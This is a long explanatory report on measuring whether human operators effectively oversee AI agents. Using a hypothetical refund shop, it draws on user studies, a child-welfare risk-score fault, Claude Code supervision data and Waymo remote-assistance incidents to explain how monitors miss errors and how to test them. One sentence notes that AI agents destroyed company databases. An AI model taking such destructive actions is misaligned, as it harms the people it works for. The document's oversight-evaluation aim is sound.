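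| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new interface. The combined score of 77% does not show that error detection failed to improve.

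A sample this small can't show that the interface has no effect on error detection. Even if all 48 judgements of wrong answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 28 points worse to 28 points better. The interval for speed includes zero, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it was one of several comparisons. The rise in misplaced confidence is a serious warning and should be tested with a larger sample.

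Small studies are better for finding out how people fail. Twelve participants were enough to show that people can overlook an estimated price. The study also suggested that the misplaced confidence may have come from the new interface, which put a green tick beside every requirement the agent's trace listed as met, including those the agent had not met. At the refund shop, a tick beside "Both parcels returned" should come from the warehouse record, not from the agent.

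### Feeling careful and being careful

Operators may look and feel diligent without finding anything. In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, reported an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers measured three kinds of oversight, with these results for the silent defects:

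| Kind of oversight | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Participants' ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness | In 34 of 43 misses, confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | Extra tests, code inspection and questions to the agent | Participants made extra checks in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether participants fixed the defect | They fixed 28 of 71 |

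Most participants who missed a defect had therefore made extra checks, but often ones that could not expose it. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in finding and fixing defects. Participants examined a risk related to the task's requirements in 40 of the 71 tasks. In 35 they produced evidence that could expose the defect, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed two more defects by less targeted means.

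A builder can use this breakdown to decide what to improve. If refund operators never open the warehouse record, it should be more prominent. If they open it but overlook the missing parcel, the display should put the two parcel numbers side by side. If they notice the problem but release the payment anyway, they may lack time or authority.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but their confidence was similar in both. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more useful. Participants were more likely to have found the defect when they rated themselves more thorough than usual, but those who generally rated themselves highly were not necessarily more careful than those who gave themselves lower ratings.

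The study did not compare interfaces, so it can't show which explanation would have helped. Participants fixed 75% of one kind of defect and 8% of another, so a test with only one or two planted errors could make almost any tool look good or bad.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Despite the results so far, explanations may still help people find errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help when they make checking an answer less work than redoing the task.

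Suppose the refund operator's time costs €0.50 a minute, and a payment of average size has a 5% chance of being wrong. A full check takes seven minutes and costs €3.50, but prevents an average loss of only €3 even if it catches every error, so it makes sense to accept the agent's decision without checking. Now suppose the agent's reason links to the two parcel numbers, so the operator can compare them in one minute, at a cost of €0.50. Even if this check catches only 80% of the errors, it prevents an average loss of €2.40, so it is worth making.

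A reason such as "This claim resembles many valid claims" has no such effect. The operator can't verify it without redoing the whole job, so checking still costs €3.50 and the operator has more to read.

This would explain some of the disappointing results. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could see which parts of an image the model had relied on, but still had to diagnose the patient themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments and offers a related account. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but did little for people judging whether texts were positive or negative, where the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people didn't already have. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

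At the refund shop, a week of decisions made without explanations might show that operators already spot blurred photographs but seldom compare parcel numbers. The builder should then show the parcel numbers and leave the photographs as they are.

Easy checks can also draw attention away from harder ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants often verified the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. They also had trouble judging whether the agent's search was complete, because links show only what the agent found. Operators will therefore still need to make some full checks.

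### Making people think first

People may accept an easy answer even when checking it would take little effort. A cognitive forcing function is a step in the interface that makes people think about the case before or while they use the AI's advice. The refund screen could hide the agent's reason until the operator has looked at the records and chosen "hold" or "release".

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps can reduce over-reliance. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, seeing the formula did no harm once people had made their own estimates. This fits the finding but supports it only indirectly, because the experiment changed other things too.

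Choosing first takes extra effort, as Mishra and colleagues note. If it adds one minute to each seven-minute check, an operator with a long queue can check about 52 claims a day instead of 60. An operator who used to recognise 70% of the errors they saw would then have to recognise 80% to catch the same number.

But with the stricter refund alert, the operator has only 41 claims to examine. At eight minutes each, they take less than five and a half hours, so the extra step fits into the day. A builder should use such prompts where there are few cases and errors have serious consequences. They would be a poor choice for the driver at the cones, because the driver has only four seconds.

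### How to run the test

The refund shop wants to know whether showing the agent's reason helps operators stop wrong payments. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the outcomes beforehand.** The two main ones are the share of wrong payments that operators hold and the share of correct payments that they hold needlessly. Time, workload and confidence are secondary.
2. **Collect seeded errors.** The best source is the agent's own past mistakes, in the proportions in which they occur. Each must be one that the operator could have found with the records on the screen. The shop needs several dozen, because some will be much harder to find than others.
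3. **Keep the agent's original reasons, including the false ones.** If the builder writes new reasons for the test, they may contain hints that the agent would never give.
4. **Assign operators to two groups at random.** Both groups see the claim, the agent's decision and the same records. Only one sees the reasons. If the reasons contain links to the evidence, a third group can see the links alone, to show which part helps.
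5. **Let operators practise.** They should know the refund rules and the screen before the test begins. The shop should tell them that some claims contain mistakes, but not how many or which.
6. **Reproduce the working day.** Operators need the usual deadline, number of claims and interruptions.
7. **Record each step.** For every claim, the software logs which records the operator opened, how long they took, what they decided and how confident they were.

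The error rate is the hardest part to reproduce. In the third Magentic-UI study, half of the answers were wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in two-thirds of their tasks. People who meet so many errors may become unusually alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

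The test should therefore use the error rate that operators would face at work. The shop's operator works from the alerts, of which 12 in 41 flag real errors. At that rate, an operator would see ten errors in about 34 claims, or about four hours of work. If the test used randomly chosen refunds, of which 2% are wrong, each operator would need about 500 claims, or more than eight working days, to see ten errors.

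Suppose the test produces these results:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments held | 50% | 65% |
| Correct payments held needlessly | 5% | 20% |

On a day with 12 true alerts and 29 false ones, operators who see reasons would stop 1.8 more wrong payments than operators who don't, saving €108. They would also delay about 4.4 more correct payments, costing €26, so the shop would gain about €82. If operators checked 60 random claims instead, those who see reasons would stop only 0.18 more wrong payments and delay 8.8 more correct ones, and the shop would lose about €42 a day.

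The reasons have also made operators more suspicious but no better at judging payments. Their d′, the measure of separation used for the refund alert, falls from about 1.6 to 1.2. The shop might do better to leave out the reasons and tell operators to hold more of the doubtful payments.

The shop can find out whether operators improve on the agent by comparing their final decisions with the agent's original ones on the same claims. It already has a record of both, so it needs no new data. Measuring how well operators decide without seeing the agent's decisions would require another group.

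### How many operators the test needs

The shop has to choose the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose operators without reasons catch half of the seeded errors, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, the number of decisions about seeded errors in each group is approximately:

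n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. With 0.50 and 0.65, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 decisions per group.

That assumes every decision is independent, but decisions by the same operator are correlated, because a careful operator will tend to get most of them right. If each operator sees m seeded errors and the correlation within operators is ρ, the shop has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs 317 decisions per group, or about 32 operators in each group and 64 in total.

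| Catch rate to detect, up from 50% | Errors per operator | Correlation | Operators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.1 | 74 |
| 65% | 10 | 0.1 | 32 |
| 65% | 20 | 0.1 | 25 |
| 65% | 10 | 0.3 | 62 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.1 | 7 |

Doubling the errors per operator reduces the number of operators needed by only seven per group. With a correlation of 0.1, the shop would need at least 17 operators per group however many errors each one saw. A pilot can roughly estimate the correlation, but the shop should allow for a higher value and for dropouts.

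Every seeded error should appear equally often in both groups. The analysis should account for differences between errors as well as between operators, for example with a statistical model that includes both. If all 64 operators see the same ten errors, the result may hold only for those ten. Accounting for both kinds of difference can require a larger sample than the one calculated with the formula.

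The refund shop has one operator, so it can't run this test alone. The company that sells the agent could run it with operators from many shops. Or a few operators could each work both with and without the reasons, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. Half of them should start with the reasons and half without, because people may improve during the test. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results.

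A test with seven operators in each group can detect only very large improvements, and the formula is less reliable with so few people. If the test finds no significant difference, the shop should report the confidence interval rather than conclude that the reasons have no effect. An interval from −10 to 35 points would leave the question open, while one from −4 to 5 points would be good evidence that the reasons don't raise the catch rate by the 15 points the shop had hoped for.

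## Check what happens in real use

A test lasting a few hours can show that the refund agent's reasons help operators stop wrong payments, but operators will then use those reasons for months. Real errors may be days or weeks apart. Shifts can be long. Aurora (2026), a US driverless truck company, puts the people who assist its trucks on 12-hour day or night shifts. Managers may press operators to get through more cases than anyone did in the test. Operators also keep learning, and may work out which warnings matter or find that nothing seems to go wrong when they stop reading the warnings.

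Some evidence from real use consists of people's impressions. Anthropic (2025), for example, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work. Logs record behaviour, such as how often people interrupt an agent. Checking whether operators caught errors requires outcome data, which link each decision to what turned out to be right. The sepsis alert looked much better in its maker's figures than in outcome data from a hospital that used it.

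### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the most useful outcome data exist because of a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of child abuse or neglect. The workers decide which reports the county investigates. One model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, another predicted whether someone would report the family again, and workers saw the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

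The fault made some database queries return zeros for facts about a family, so some scores were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and decided:

| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
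| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| All reports marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Workers made good decisions when the score was too low. They investigated the highest-risk families at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported their decisions. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

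Workers compensated less for scores that were too high. More than half of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory still led to an investigation, and at lower scores workers showed no clear sign of correcting for overestimates. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations, because workers had to consider more than risk.

The study doesn't show that workers knew which scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and read the family's records would have made many of the same decisions. Workers did pay some attention to the score. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the families who qualified for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But their good decisions on single cases didn't amount to systemic oversight, because they apparently didn't discover the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think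 workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

The tool gave no explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations help. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to workers' access to those records and partly to their experience making decisions without a score. People hired after the tool arrived may not do as well.

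### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has far more data, but mostly on behaviour. It describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needed no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
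| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was. The comparison may also reflect who kept using the tool, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have supervised it differently from the start.

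Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Users supplied corrections or missing technical context in 32% of them, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupt nine times per 100 turns. If their reasons are the same as everyone else's, they supply corrections or context in only about three of those interruptions. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the logs do not show how many mistakes occurred without an interruption.

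Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to measuring outcomes. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, so the fall doesn't show whether people became better or worse at supervising it.

Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, where oversight was probably harder. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that a builder could examine those closely.

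Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default when Anthropic collected these data. Auto mode has since become the default, so a later rise in automatic approval would be poor evidence that users trust Claude Code more.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's taxis drive themselves but ask a remote agent for advice when a scene is ambiguous, such as at a closed lane. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Agents don't watch the cars between requests. They answer a question or suggest a path, usually within seconds, and the car can reject the advice.

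Other companies divide control differently. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Zoox's staff see the car's sensor data and planned actions in a view similar to a transparency display. The companies have not published results that show which arrangement works best.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help their self-driving cars, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo calls such figures trade secrets and says its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. But without knowing how many answers agents give and how many are wrong, outsiders can't tell how reliable the advice is.

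During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars sent so many requests for help at once that a backlog formed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and some added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

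A queue of requests can grow quickly. If 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, 600 are waiting after ten minutes, and a new request waits more than four minutes. Cars can also block each other, as noted in a comment from Stanford CIS, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. An interface that presents each car separately makes this hard.

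Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of taxis in service. A refund shop could likewise slow its agent when the operator's queue gets too long.

Remote staff can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

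Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake wasn't unique to remote assistance. The car could reject bad advice, but that didn't prevent the mistake. A builder should test this safeguard by giving the car wrong answers, and could require a second opinion before one answer overrides a cautious stop. In another case, which the NTSB is also investigating, a Waymo car hit a student, who had minor injuries. The remote agent helped only after the collision, by calling the emergency services and then directing the car to the kerb.

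Overall crash figures can't separate the car's contribution from that of its remote staff, and they can hide a specific weakness. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Yet California barred them from freeways in November 2026, after several entered an active construction closure. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the regulator found that cars kept entering such zones. After repairing a specific weakness, a builder therefore has to measure that weakness directly.

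Under California's new rules, companies will report more data on collisions and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Response time is easy to verify, but the agent in the school-bus case also had to answer correctly.

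### When users' questions change the display

Real use can also reveal what a display lacks. Researchers at MIT use the term "usable machine learning" for explanations combined with whatever else people need to act on a model's output. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners to find out what made predictions hard to use, then built a tool that shows how much each fact contributed to a score. They evaluated it through the screeners' feedback, which is useful for design but doesn't show whether decisions improved.

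The group later worked on wind turbines, where a model predicts when brake pads will fail. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the power company's staff asked to see similar turbines from the past and what had happened to them. Their feedback also led the researchers to show whether a feature made failure more or less likely, not only how important it was. The researchers replaced their complex interface with a simpler one so that they could make such changes quickly.

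Most of these requests came through a team of analysts who understood both turbines and machine learning. The researchers call such people "bridges". Operators are often too busy to advise on design and may not know what a model could show them. A bridge can help, but may also ask for features that analysts like but operators never open, so the builder should check the logs after each change.

The researchers had difficulty choosing a measure of success. Total downtime matters most to the company, but depends on many other things. Brake-pad failures are more specific, but happen only about once a month across all the turbines, so about one three-month period in 20 would have none by chance alone. The researchers therefore favoured the share of alerts that staff investigate. This is practical to track, but a more persuasive display could raise it even if the extra investigations found nothing.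 They planned to compare one to three months of use with similar past periods and had no results to report.

### What a field trial would need

None of these deployments compared operators who had an explanation tool with operators who did not. The refund agent's vendor could make this comparison by introducing the reasons to shops in random order. For some weeks, some shops would have reasons and others would not, all in the same season and with the same version of the agent. This method doesn't require showing operators false information, and showing it would be unethical at a child-welfare hotline.

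Such a trial needs a large sample because errors are rare. Suppose 1.2% of the payments that shops release are wrong, and the vendor wants to detect a fall to 0.9%. Auditors would have to check about 18,000 released payments in each group. At seven minutes per payment, that is over 2,100 hours of work per group. Measuring the catch rate with planted errors takes a much smaller sample, so the vendor could do that and use a smaller audit to look for unexpected harm.

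### What the refund shop should record

A single shop can't run that trial, but it can monitor its own oversight. For each claim, its software should record the version of the agent and display, along with:

| Record | What the shop learns |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown and opened | Whether the operator had a chance to notice the problem |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether a real check was possible |
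| Decision and reason | When and why the operator overrode the agent |
| Correct result, from a later audit | Whether the operator was right |
| Outcome of each hold or recall | Whether the intervention worked |

Companies often omit the last two. Some companies lost databases to AI agents and learned only afterwards whether they could restore the data. The shop should count a recall as successful when the money returns, not when the operator presses the button.

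The audit needs a random sample of released payments as well as the payments the operator held. Otherwise, the shop will never see most of the errors the operator missed. The auditor should decide what the shop owed before seeing the operator's decision.

With the stricter refund alert, the operator stops about 8.4 of the day's 20 wrong payments, so roughly 1.2% of released payments are wrong. An auditor who checks 50 released payments a week, which takes almost six hours, should find about five errors in eight weeks. Finding ten or more would be a good reason to investigate, because the chance of that is only about 2% if the true rate hasn't changed.

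### How to plant test cases safely

Planted errors give faster information about the operator. The shop could add one to the queue each day:

1. Copy an old claim that the agent settled wrongly, with records that reveal the error. Replace the customer's personal details.
2. Mark the copy in the payment software, where the operator can't see it. The software must block any payment or message even if the operator approves the claim.
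3. Check this block before the first test by deliberately releasing a planted claim.
4. Tell operators that the shop plants errors, and show them each one afterwards.
5. Exclude planted claims from the shop's accounts, its error statistics and any data that could retrain the agent.

If the operator catches 42 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 80%. The interval is wide even with 60 errors, so a single bad week is weak evidence. Planting one error a day hardly changes how common errors are, whereas planting ten might make the operator unusually alert.

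Live tests aren't an option in some jobs. Planting an error in a moving car would be unsafe, but remote staff can practise on recordings, as Waymo's remote staff do during training.

### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are easy to collect, so managers may use them to judge oversight. Suppose three operators each review 1,000 decisions and override 50 of them, or 5%:

| Operator | Agent's errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Share of errors caught | Errors after review |
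|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checks the evidence | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 10 |
| B picks almost at random | 50 | 3 | 47 | 6% | 94 |
| C corrects only obvious errors | 300 | 50 | 0 | 17% | 250 |

Operator A makes the agent's results much better, while B makes them worse. C is right every time but misses most of the errors. A manager who saw only the 5% could not tell the three apart.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. The rate may fall because the agent has improved, because operators are tired, or because a manager has started to question every override. The Allegheny study could interpret overrides only because its researchers could recalculate the scores.

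### When to retrain operators and when to retest the agent

Planted errors and audits together can separate problems with the operator from problems with the agent:

| Result | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss more planted errors | Fatigue, workload or lost practice | Reduce the workload, then retrain |
| Operators catch planted errors as before, but audits find more missed errors | The agent fails in new ways | Test the agent again and update its list of weak spots |
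| Operators notice errors but release the payments | Pressure or unclear authority | Change the targets or the rules |
| Operators hold or recall the right payments, but the money still goes out or doesn't come back | A faulty control | Repair the control |

Planted errors come from the agent's past mistakes, so a good score on them does not protect against new kinds of mistakes. When an audit finds a new kind, the shop should add it to the collection.

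Driverless-car companies train staff both on a schedule and after mistakes. Waymo retrains its remote agents every six months, and takes them off live work immediately after a mistake until they complete remedial training. Taking them off protects the next passenger, but might discourage agents from reporting their own errors. Aurora also checks whether its tools and procedures contributed to a mistake. Waymo measures how quickly agents handle requests too, and a company that does this has to make sure speed doesn't count for more than accuracy.

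### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Even careful monitoring does not settle whether an organisation should use the system at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. An agency can then use the presence of a human to legitimise a faulty or controversial system without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the operator.

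In a hypothetical example, an agency would accept an unsupervised system with a 2% error rate but not one with a 4% rate. It adopts the 4% system anyway because a person will check the results. If that person catches 40% of the errors and makes no new ones, 2.4% of the results are still wrong, which is more than with the 2% system and no overseer.

The Allegheny study provides a partial answer. Hotline workers compensated for many scores that were too low, whereas a fully automatic system would have acted on all of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue for leaving people free to override the scores. But these workers had their own records, relevant experience and a supervisor who could approve exceptions. Their success is a reason to provide those conditions, since people without them may not do as well. The study also can't establish whether a county should score families for risk at all.

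Another reply is that a weak check may be better than none, especially where a single error can be disastrous. That holds only if the organisation doesn't accept a worse system because it has the check. Green's proposal would let agencies keep human overseers, but they would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would review both before adoption.

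Blame is harder to handle, because the operator's mistake is often the most visible one. In the school-bus case, investigators who stopped at the operator's wrong "No" would overlook the company's decision to let that answer release the car. The refund shop can reduce this risk by naming, before launch, who is responsible for the agent's error rate, the operator's workload and the controls. It should also use its measured catch rate, rather than the one it hopes for, to decide in advance which results would make it withdraw the agent.
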